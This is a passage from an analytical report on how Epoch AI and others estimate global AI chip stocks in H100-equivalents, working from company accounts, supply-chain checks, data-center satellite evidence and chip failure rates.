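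The memory part of that argument is weaker than it looks. A 910C has much less memory bandwidth than a Blackwell, but the gap in computing power is proportionally larger. The 910C therefore has more bandwidth per H100e, 4.1 terabytes per second against 3.2, and a Huawei fleet would have more total memory bandwidth than a Blackwell fleet with the same H100e count. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* likewise finds that Huawei is more competitive at running models, where memory is the limit, and that Nvidia's lead is greatest in training.

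ChinaTalk's argument about networking is stronger. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, and the links between chips are much slower than a chip's own memory. Together, eight B200s have 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth but only 14.4 of network bandwidth. A fleet of weak chips has to split the same work more ways, so it spends more of its time waiting on the network, and at some point adding chips stops helping. H100e doesn't account for this. When the American government restricted chip exports in October 2022, partly by network bandwidth, Nvidia made the H800 for China, with roughly an H100's arithmetic speed and slower links. ChinaTalk's supply estimate counts each of its 116,423 H800s as one H100e.

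Software also affects how much of a chip's peak speed a user gets. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable compared with Nvidia's. H100e counts a chip's full rated speed, but ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Huawei's chips reach theirs.

### Why analysts still use it

People who use H100e mostly accept these criticisms. Epoch AI calls it an "imperfect proxy" but argues that operations per second is the most useful single number because AI chips exist to perform operations. ChinaTalk criticizes the measure in both articles but still uses it in its own estimate, for lack of a better one.

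H100e is practical because it needs only one number per chip, and that number is usually public. Real performance depends on the model, the software and the required response time. For example, each Blackwell chip in a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s in H100e. Nvidia projects that a cluster of them would train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters 4 times as fast as the same number of H100s, and would answer users in real time 30 times as fast. On its current H100 page, Nvidia cites SemiAnalysis tests from April 2026 in which a B200 produced text at $0.02 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and an H100 at $0.09. The difference is a factor of 4.5, but the two chips ran different software. An analyst who wanted to replace 2.5 would have to choose among these numbers, most of which come from Nvidia, the company selling the chip.

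It is easier to correct for memory when comparing two chips for a stated purpose. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that a training cluster built from the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip proposed for China, would cost about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster if it had to match that cluster in both peak speed and memory bandwidth. This estimate applies to one purchase and does not provide a unit for adding up a whole country's chips.

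How much the flaws of the H100-equivalent matter depends on which chips are in the total. H100s and Blackwells have similar memory bandwidth per H100e, so a total made up mostly of those two chips would change little if it were weighted by bandwidth instead. Epoch AI puts the world's cumulative stock at about 20 million H100e, of which China's H20s are about 1 percent. Counting each H20 as a full H100 would raise the world total by 6 percent. The same change would raise ChinaTalk's estimate for China by 45 percent, from 2.8 million H100e to about 4.1 million.

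## Estimating chips sold from company accounts

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the company's quarterly reported revenue. It isolates the revenue from AI chips, splits it between chip models and divides each part by an average price. The prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by executives, and they cause most of the uncertainty in the estimate.

### The Nvidia model, step by step

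Nvidia's accounts divide data center revenue into compute, which is mainly GPUs and servers, and networking, which is the switches and cables that connect them. Epoch AI starts its estimate of chips sold from the compute revenue.

| Period | Data center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
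| February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

For the earliest period Nvidia gave no such split, and Epoch AI assumed that compute was 75 percent.

Compute revenue also includes some software and rented cloud capacity, which brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI therefore treats 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue as hardware. An error in this share would probably change the chip count by only a few percent.

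Dividing the hardware revenue between chip generations is harder, because Nvidia gives no regular breakdown. Epoch AI estimates one from executives' quarterly statements to investors. Nvidia attributed $11 billion to Blackwell in the quarter ending January 2025, and a quarter later it put Blackwell at nearly 70 percent of data center compute revenue. Epoch AI roughly estimates the H20's share from China's share of revenue, which was about 13 percent in 2024. Nvidia never separated the H200 from the H100, so Epoch AI counts the two together.

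Then come the prices. For the B200, Epoch AI had several kinds of evidence that did not agree:

- Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000.
- Epoch AI's estimate of the production cost, about $6,400, gives a price of $25,000 to $32,000 if Nvidia earns a gross margin of 75 to 80 percent on it.
- Analysts' prices for a whole NVL72 rack come to between $36,000 and $49,000 per GPU, but a rack contains networking equipment that Nvidia records under a different heading.

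Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 in a GB200 system. It describes the last step of its estimate, widening the range a little, as "somewhat unprincipled". For the B300 it uses $38,000 to $49,000.

Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in its first large quarter, which ran from late October 2024 to late January 2025. Dividing that by about $37,200, the geometric mean of the low and high prices of $33,000 and $42,000, gives 296,000 packages. Epoch AI assumes that sales are even within a quarter, so about 71 percent of these packages, or 211,000, belong to the last three months of 2024. The table behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists 201,198 for those months. The deduction for software and cloud income probably explains part of the 5 percent difference.

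Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to express its uncertainty. The simulation repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input from its assumed range and calculates the number of chips. The estimate is the median of the results, and the interval covers the middle 90 percent. For H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024, the estimate is about 681,000, with an interval from 580,000 to 797,000. The top of that interval is 1.37 times the bottom, compared with 1.28 times for the assumed 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000, so the price alone accounts for most of the width.

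### Four million Hoppers or five

In October 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, based on its split of Nvidia's compute revenue. The number of chips this implies depends on the average price assumed.

| Average revenue per chip | Hopper chips from $126 billion |
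|---|---|
| $25,000 | 5.0 million |
| $28,000 | 4.5 million |
| $30,000 | 4.2 million |
| $31,500 | 4.0 million |

Huang's own average price would give 5 million chips, and he is unlikely to have rounded that down to 4 million. An average price of $30,000 would give 4.2 million, which would fit his figure. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million.

That leaves $26 billion in revenue to explain. Huang may have rounded heavily. Nvidia also sells some GPUs inside complete servers and counts the other parts as compute revenue. An eight-GPU H100 server costs about 38 percent more than its GPUs alone, but other companies assemble most servers. One estimate from 2023 implies that these extra parts brought in less than 10 percent of data center revenue, which would be at most about $13 billion of the $126 billion. The L40 sales that Epoch AI leaves out might add $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. Each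 additional percentage point of revenue from software would add $1.3 billion. None of these is large enough alone, though several together might be. Epoch AI may also have attributed some A100 or Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

The 4.3 million estimate is weaker confirmation of Huang's 4 million than it appears, because Epoch AI used his number to help set its price assumptions. Reports put the H100 at $20,000 to $25,000 by late 2024, yet the model's range for that year starts at $25,000, and Epoch AI gives Huang's disclosure as one reason for raising it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a similar adjustment in January 2026. The program had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the error pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. Huang's disclosure is good evidence and it was reasonable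 to use it, but the resulting estimate can't also verify his figure.

### The missing Blackwells

The model gives 2.54 million Blackwell packages through October 2025 (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s). Huang's figure of 6 million dies converts to 3 million packages, so the model's total is about 15 percent lower. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because 2.54 million packages would contain only about 5 million dies.

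Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, which would explain part of the discrepancy. Its model has 300,000 more Hoppers than Huang's figure. At about $28,000 each, those chips account for $8.4 billion, equal to roughly 210,000 Blackwells at the model's average price. Reassigning that revenue to Blackwell would close the Hopper gap and a little under half of the Blackwell gap.

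The Blackwell prices may also be too high. The middle of Epoch AI's price ranges implies that the 2.54 million Blackwells it counts brought in about $100 billion. If that money paid for 3 million packages, the average price was about $33,400, which is near the bottom of the B200 range and below the whole B300 range. Adding the $8.4 billion from Hopper raises the average to $36,200, about 8 percent below the price the model uses. A price that much lower is quite plausible, since Epoch AI prices every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300, though some buyers took cheaper standalone chips, and it groups the less powerful B100 with the B200.

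The two sources' totals are much closer, at 6.84 million Hoppers and Blackwells in the model and 7 million from Huang. Replacing the model's figures with Huang's would remove 300,000 H100e of Hoppers and add about 1.15 million H100e of Blackwells, or somewhat less if the Blackwells missing from the model were B100s. The net increase in computing power would be roughly 0.85 million H100e, or 4 percent of Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million.

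### When the accounts show less

AMD reports a single data center figure that combines its Instinct AI chips with ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate Instinct revenue as well as chip prices. Its one firm number for 2024 is AMD's statement that Instinct sales exceeded $5 billion, and it uses a few remarks to divide that sum across the year. For the second quarter of 2025, it estimates Instinct revenue at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. If all of that revenue had come from the MI325X, one of the chips on sale then, AMD would have sold between 40,000 and 130,000 chips at a price of $10,000 to $20,000 each.

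Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so there is no sales revenue to start from. Epoch AI instead uses the accounts of Broadcom, the American chip company that turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders their production. Epoch AI estimates what Google paid Broadcom and divides that amount by an estimated price per TPU.

Broadcom had $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom accelerators account for 65 to 70 percent of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, and networking chips for the rest. Nearly all of the accelerator revenue came from Google and Meta. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Google's share was therefore around $7 billion to $7.5 billion. For 2025, the same steps give about $13 billion for custom accelerators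 and roughly $12 billion for Google. Google's capital spending grew by about 75 percent that year, and applying this rate to its 2024 share gives a similar answer.

Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of making the chip (the compute die, memory, packaging and assembly). It puts the production cost of a TPUv7 at $4,600 to $5,500. Broadcom's gross margin on custom chips is probably about 60 percent, and the price is the cost divided by one minus the margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a margin of 50 percent, $12,500 at 60 percent and $14,300 at 65 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate of the TPUv7's price is $12,000. Two outside reports give $12,000 and $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm whose other TPU prices closely match Epoch AI's gives $8,000. At $8,000 instead of $12,000, the same amount of money would buy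 50 percent more chips.

The mix of TPU generations matters even more for estimates of computing power. The table shows what $1 billion buys at Epoch AI's median prices.

| TPU version | Median price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 192,000 |

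Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the mix of TPU versions, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with people who know about TPU production. In January 2026, after such advice, it revised its assumptions, mainly by assuming that Google switched sooner to newer versions. According to Epoch AI's record of the change, the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 percent and their estimated computing power by 36 percent.

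The method is becoming harder to apply because Broadcom's customers are changing. When Broadcom reported results in September 2026, Tan said that shipments of Google's own TPUs, TPUs for Anthropic, and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. He expected AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion in the following quarter. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had also begun shipping a new TPU, the 8i, and OpenAI's first chip. For a quarter in spring 2026, Epoch AI assumed that TPUs made up 85 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, and each new customer makes such an assumption less certain. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e, double the computing power of the quarter before.

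### Trainium2: 2.5 million or 1.4 million

No company's accounts list Amazon's Trainium chips as a separate item. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 5 February Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure in March and now publishes the reasoning behind its old estimate alongside it.

The old estimate started from data centers. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that about a million Trainium2 chips were running at two Project Rainier sites at the end of 2025. To scale this up to all of Amazon, Epoch AI assumed that the two sites held 70 to 85 percent of the chips Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. The 60 to 90 percent range was a rough guess.

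Depending on which ends of the ranges are right, 1.03 million chips at the two sites imply a total of 1.35 million to 2.46 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range and Epoch AI's first estimate is at the top. A total of 2.5 million would have required about 1.5 million Trainium2 chips outside the two sites, while Amazon's figure implies fewer than 400,000. The most likely mistake is therefore that Epoch AI greatly overestimated how many chips Amazon had elsewhere. The site counts may also have been too high, since the 90 percent interval for the larger site is 500,000 to 1 million.

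Epoch AI was also more confident than the evidence allowed. In a note to its January data table, it wrote that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million Trainium2 shipments, although elsewhere it ranks its Trainium estimates as its least certain. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used the factory capacity set aside for Amazon to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year, which fits Amazon's total much better.

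Amazon wrote that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed", and "landed" could mean delivered or already in operation. Epoch AI wants to count delivered chips, but "fully subscribed" suggests that Amazon meant chips in operation, since customers can only use chips that run. If so, Amazon had received more than 1.4 million. But the statement seems to describe early February, and Epoch AI was estimating the total for the end of 2025, five weeks earlier. Epoch AI expected Amazon to receive about 390,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly 150,000 in five weeks, which would make the year-end total lower. A delay of about five weeks between delivery and use would cancel out this difference. Epoch AI kept 1.4 million as its year-end estimate, with a suggested error of about 10 percent.

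### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei does not publish Ascend revenue or unit sales, so Epoch AI compares other people's estimates. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips, Bernstein 700,000 and SemiAnalysis about 805,000. Bloomberg reported 300,000 for the 910C alone. Epoch AI chose 800,000, close to SemiAnalysis's figure, because SemiAnalysis published far more detail and has more expertise in semiconductors.

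*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), the SemiAnalysis study behind the high figure, looked at the parts Huawei had available. It reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's totals for 2024 and 2025 require about 1.9 million dies, so this stock could have covered both years without any dies made in China. The study also counts 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese buyers had acquired from abroad. HBM is the fast memory that sits beside the compute dies in a package. A 910C uses eight stacks and a 910B uses four, so Epoch AI's totals require about 7.6 million stacks.

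These supplies make 800,000 possible but do not prove that Huawei made that many. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, both numbers could be right, but the department's wording does not make clear what it counted. Epoch AI gives an interval for Huawei's unit counts but warns in its data table against taking the interval too literally, because it is not based on a revenue model.

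Counting parts can also give the wrong total when a maker changes its chip design. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million for that year. Half are 950PRs, which probably use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. The rest are 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 950DTs. A *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans also gave 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many, with about 25 times the total computing power.

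Cambricon's sales are easier to estimate because its annual report gives unit counts. It made 127,673 chips in 2025, up 409.84 percent from 2024, and sold 117,436, up 201.57 percent. These growth rates imply that it made about 25,000 chips and sold about 38,900 in 2024. Epoch AI counts the 25,000 as sales of the Siyuan 590 and the other 13,900 sold as Cambricon's tiny chips for other devices.

For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that the tiny chips still sold for about 470 yuan each. Their revenue that year was 3.39 million yuan, which implies that about 7,200 were sold and that the remaining 110,000 chips were Siyuan 590s. Halving the assumed price would double the number of tiny chips to 14,400 but reduce the number of Siyuan 590s by only 7 percent, to 103,000.

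The 2024 figure is less certain. Cambricon's production total covers all its products, so using it as the number of Siyuan 590s sold assumes that the company made almost no tiny chips that year and filled orders for them from stock. Epoch AI has better evidence from outside analysts, who also estimated 25,000 to 26,000, and from ByteDance's reported purchase of about 20,000. That purchase would be 80 percent of the total, close to the 79 percent of revenue that came from Cambricon's largest customer, which is widely thought to be ByteDance.

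### Checking the counts against factory supply

A sales estimate is too high if it exceeds the number of chips the world's factories could have made. Epoch AI checks its figures for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by calculating how much of three scarce inputs their chips needed and comparing the result with the world's supply. The inputs are advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and CoWoS, a process TSMC uses to join the dies and memory into one package.

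The calculation starts from the sales estimates and moves them back in time, because a chip sold in April used its wafer and memory weeks earlier. Epoch AI assumes ten weeks for the wafer and eight for memory and packaging. It then converts chips into materials, allowing for those that fail:

wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that survive assembly)

For a chip with several compute dies, the first term is the number of complete sets of dies that fit on a wafer. Packaging and memory have similar formulas.

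A count of Nvidia's sales leaves out chips that it made but did not sell, though these also used up materials and belong in a count of its production. When the US blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Accountants value stock at production cost, so dividing the write-off by Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported another 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025.

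On the supply side, Epoch AI estimates the number of advanced wafers TSMC sells by dividing its revenue from them by an estimated price per wafer. It interpolates between published estimates of CoWoS capacity and takes the size of the HBM market, about $35 billion in 2025, from memory makers and analysts.

| Input | Share of 2025 world supply used by the four designers | Used by Nvidia alone |
|---|---|---|
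| HBM | about 90% | 69% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 59% |
| Advanced logic wafers | about 10% | 7% |

HBM and packaging supplies limit how many chips the four designers could have made. If the number of chips had been 20 percent higher across the board, the companies would have needed more of both than existed. A large undercount is therefore unlikely, at least if the supply estimates are sound. The wafer figure does not provide a useful check, because the designers could have made several times as many chips before running out of wafers.

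Checking chip estimates against the size of the HBM market is much less useful for catching errors in a single product. The 460,000 Blackwells missing from Epoch AI's model would have needed $1.3 billion to $2 billion of HBM at $15 per gigabyte. About $3.5 billion of the 2025 market is not assigned to any of the four designers, which is enough to cover the missing chips. The check would not have caught the mistaken Trainium2 estimate either. The extra 1.1 million chips, each with about as much memory as an H100, would have used around $1.3 billion of HBM, out of a market of $53 billion over 2024 and 2025.

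The unassigned share of the HBM market reached 36 percent, or $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December, before new US export controls took effect at the end of the month. Epoch AI values these stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. In the next quarter the unassigned share fell to 15 percent. This suggests that the method can detect a real buyer outside the dataset, though about $1 billion of the fourth-quarter amount remains unexplained.

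Outside analysts mostly agree with Epoch AI on how much CoWoS packaging and HBM each designer used. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia took 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, against Epoch AI's 187,000, and TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68 percent, against Epoch AI's 69 percent. For the chips Broadcom handles, JP Morgan's estimate of 96,000 wafers in 2025 is well above Epoch AI's 81,000 for TPUs, possibly because it includes chips for Meta. JP Morgan does not publish its method, so it is hard to know whether it started from the same public information as Epoch AI, which treats the agreement as independent validation.

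### The world total and how fast it grows

Adding up these estimates gives a world total. Epoch AI announced a total of more than 15 million H100e on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The newest total in Epoch AI's published methodology is about 20 million, of which more than 10 million were sold in 2025. Its study of the leading AI developers' compute use dates the 20 million to the end of 2025.

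Both figures therefore describe roughly the same period, and one more quarter of sales probably explains most of the difference. When Epoch AI built the January version, Nvidia's accounts ran only to October 2025. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, lists fourth-quarter sales of 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei, which add up to 4.5 million. In the meantime, Epoch AI also revised its TPU estimate, which raised the total, and corrected its Trainium2 estimate, which removed about 0.7 million H100e.

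The 20 million is now out of date. Epoch AI updated its sales data on 24 November 2026, and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, estimates that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting the roughly 8 million H100e sold in the second half of 2025 from the 20 million leaves about 12 million in mid-2025, and growth of 2.6 times would bring that to about 31 million by mid-2026. Bloomberg Economics gave 18.3 million H100e for Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60 percent of the world's computing capacity, so this implies a similar total, but the 18.3 million also comes from Epoch AI.

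Epoch AI's published growth rates can look contradictory because they measure different things.

| What grows | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity sold to date | Since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Capacity sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Total capacity sold to date | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | about 9 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | 5 to 6 months |

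The 3.3-fold rate includes 2023, when the H100 arrived and quarterly sales grew about sixfold in a year, according to Epoch AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, reports slower growth in quarterly sales since 2024. If they keep growing at 2.5 times a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, and the latest figure of 2.6 is already close. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by July 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom has since helped to keep growth up by doubling TPU shipments in a single quarter.

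The 4.6-fold figure comes from a newer Epoch AI measure, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through long tasks. Unlike H100e, it accounts for memory and links between chips. On this index a GB300 counts as eight H200s, compared with 2.5 in H100e. The Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth rate. It also reports that a GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed when Epoch AI tested the index on an actual model, Kimi K3.

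## Delivered, installed, running, retired

Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100e covers chips that their makers had sold by the end of 2025. Some of these were still in transit or storage then, and a few had already failed. Companies publish figures for most stages of a chip's life but often don't make clear which stage they mean.

| Stage | Where a public figure comes from |
|---|---|
| Announced | Press releases, such as Anthropic's plan for up to one million TPUs |
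| Ordered | Executives' remarks, such as Nvidia's 3.6 million Blackwells for four cloud companies |
| Made | The inventory line in a chipmaker's accounts |
| Sold | Quarterly revenue, and the estimates that Epoch AI derives from it |
| Delivered | Occasional company statements, such as Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed" |
| Installed | SpaceX's "nameplate compute draw" |
| Operational | Statements that chips are "running", and Epoch AI's data on individual sites |
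| In use | Very little; average power draw is the nearest substitute |
| Retired | Very little; analysts estimate it from failure rates |

Sales totals leave out chips that Nvidia has made but not sold, and there can be a lot of them. In late January 2026 the company held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost. Epoch AI attributes about $2.45 billion of that to the 700,000 unsold H200s that Reuters reported. The remaining $6.35 billion would cover the production of about a million Blackwell B200s at Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400 each. The number of Blackwells in stock was probably lower, because the B300 costs more to make and the inventory includes Nvidia's other products.

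After a sale there is another delay while a company such as Dell or Supermicro builds the chips into servers, which then have to be shipped, installed and tested. Epoch AI assumes that all this takes one quarter, which is a reasonable guess. It also used three months in an early-2025 study of installed Nvidia hardware, and said that the figure rested on "loose priors". When it tried delays of one month and six months, the growth rate barely changed, but the estimated stock ranged from about 3 million to 5 million H100e, around a central figure of 4 million.

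### Fiscal years

Companies end their fiscal years on different dates, so chips sold in the same month can be counted in different years. Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so it covers roughly calendar 2024. Broadcom's fiscal 2025 ended on 2 November 2025. Adding the two companies' "2025" figures therefore combines years that end nine months apart.

The error is large because the market grows so fast. Nvidia's data center revenue was $115.3 billion in its fiscal 2025 and $131.4 billion in the next three quarters. Its revenue over the twelve months that match Broadcom's year was roughly $165 billion, if Blackwell's $11 billion was about a third of data center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025. The mismatched sum would leave out about $50 billion of Nvidia's sales.

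Epoch AI corrects for this by spreading each quarter's sales evenly over the quarter, but when sales of a new chip are rising quickly, this puts too many of them in the early months. For the first quarter in which Nvidia sold Blackwells in large numbers, the method assigns about 85,000 of them to January 2025, and the true number was probably higher.

### Half a million, 714,000 or a million at New Carlisle

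Chip counts for Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, differ mostly because they describe different stages. Amazon announced Project Rainier in December 2024, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*. On 17 October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud division said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses this remark to check its own estimate. Later that month Amazon called Rainier "fully operational", with nearly half a million chips.

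Amazon's announcement described Rainier as spread over several data centers, but the count fits the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, alone. Epoch AI notes that Amazon often uses the name for just that site, which probably explains the discrepancy. "Fully operational" also needs qualifying, since only seven buildings were running. Nine more had roofs, and another two were under construction.

The figure of one million comes from the same announcement, in which Amazon expected Anthropic's model, Claude, to be on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, for both training and everyday use. Amazon did not say that all the chips would be in Indiana, but SiliconANGLE reported that the campus there would have more than a million by year-end, and Epoch AI's notes also list a million as the plan for New Carlisle. In the summary at the top of its page, Amazon says Claude is "now on" more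 than a million chips, but the text below gives this as an expectation, perhaps because only one of the two was updated.

| Date | Source | Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle | Buildings running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | Head of Amazon's cloud division | About 500,000 | 7 |
| End of 2025 | Target as SiliconANGLE reported it | More than 1 million | Not given |
| 23 December 2025 | Epoch AI | About 714,000 | 11 |
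| 23 March 2026 | Epoch AI | About 1.04 million | 16 |

By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon missed the target by about three months if it applied to the site alone, but probably met it if it covered all the chips used for Claude. Epoch AI put the two Rainier sites together at 1.03 million chips, and Anthropic also used some Trainium2 chips elsewhere.

Epoch AI's figure of 714,000 chips depends mostly on which buildings it judged to be running. It estimates that each of the first sixteen buildings holds about 65,000 chips, so eleven hold 714,000 and all sixteen hold just over a million. Its 90 percent interval for late December is 500,000 to 1 million chips. The lower end is roughly what Amazon had confirmed, and the upper end is what Epoch AI took to be the planned total.

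Satellite images don't show whether chips are switched on, so Epoch AI relies on signs outside the building. In December it counted buildings 8 to 11 as operational because their roofs had been finished for more than seven months and their backup generators looked complete. In February it left out buildings 12 to 16 because a few generators still looked unfinished. By late March it included them, based on how long the earlier buildings had taken to become operational from a similar state.

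The evidence is weaker for the newest additions, buildings 17 and 18. Epoch AI lists them as operational from 19 October 2026, but its latest satellite image dates from 3 June, when contractors were still installing generators and cooling equipment. The October date comes from a rule of thumb that allows five months after the roof is complete, plus four more for testing and unfinished cooling units. These two buildings put New Carlisle first by IT power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Without them it would have 910 megawatts, less than the roughly 946 listed for Colossus 2. The ranking describes its figures as power that the sites "can already draw", which is a firmer claim than the evidence for those two buildings supports.

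They also make it harder to say how many chips the site has now. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle at 818,000 H100e, which would be about 1.24 million chips if all were Trainium2. But its figures show nearly 40 percent more computing power per megawatt in buildings 17 and 18 than in the older ones, which suggests a newer chip. This may be Trainium3, which Epoch AI expects in buildings 19 to 32, although it currently lists the site as using Trainium2.

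### Chips without power

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a gap between delivery and installation on a podcast. He said a company that can't finish buildings near power fast enough may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* and Redmond Magazine (2025) both quote these remarks.

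His claim was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. He said Microsoft had chips it could not yet use, but he did not say how many. The company lacked "warm shells", meaning empty buildings with power and the other necessities already in place. Redmond Magazine concluded that Microsoft "can't power its own datacenters", which sounds as if running sites had lost power. The magazine also suggested that the lack of power explained why Microsoft had slowed its construction earlier in the year. The slowdown may itself have partly caused the shortage of shells, since a company that builds less finishes fewer of them. Epoch AI's satellite images show that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025.

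Some idle stock is normal for any company that is buying quickly. If the total number of chips sold grows by a factor *g* each year and a chip takes *L* years to start running, then

share of all chips sold that are not yet running = 1 − *g*^(−*L*)

With growth of 2.5 times a year and a delay of one quarter, the share is 20 percent. It is 7 percent if the delay is one month and 37 percent if it is six months. So Nadella's remark shows a power shortage only if Microsoft's chips were waiting longer than usual, and he gave no figure for the wait either.

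Google Cloud used the word "online" for the capacity that Anthropic expected in 2026. The word normally means that chips are powered and connected, which is a stronger claim than "delivered" or "landed", but it does not imply that anyone is using them.

### Failure and retirement

Owners seldom announce that chips have stopped working, so analysts estimate losses from the few published failure records. Epoch AI used two for its early-2025 study. One covers 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs over six years, with a failure about every 2.9 years per GPU. The other covers 54 days of training the language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, with 268 GPU-related failures, or about one every nine years per GPU. Epoch AI assumed an average chip life of five years, a value between the two, with individual lives spread around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

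Neither record measures how long a chip lasts, because a failure may need only a restart or a repair. Epoch AI therefore treats both figures as lower bounds on a chip's life. The bell curve is also a strong assumption, because it implies that only about 2 percent of chips fail permanently in their first two years. If chips instead failed at random, once every nine years on average, and no failure could be repaired, about 20 percent would be lost after two years. The true share depends on how many failures can be repaired, which cannot be determined from the two records.

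Epoch AI also tested average chip lifespans of three and nine years. Nine years gave about the same total as five, 4 × 10²¹ operations per second at 16 bits. Three years gave 3 × 10²¹, roughly a quarter less. Epoch AI's newer sales data start in 2022 and, for simplicity, ignore failures and retirements, although it estimates that chips typically last three to six years.

Owners also retire chips that still work, usually to make room for faster ones. Epoch AI tries to record when a site closes or replaces its hardware, but finds these changes harder to track than openings. Some old chips go to a second owner and may be counted twice. Epoch AI argues that this double counting cannot add much to the total. If a chip stays with its first owner for three years while total computing power grows 2.3-fold each year, the total is twelve times as large by the time the chip changes hands. Chips old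 enough to be resold therefore make up less than a twelfth of the total.

### From chips sold to chips running

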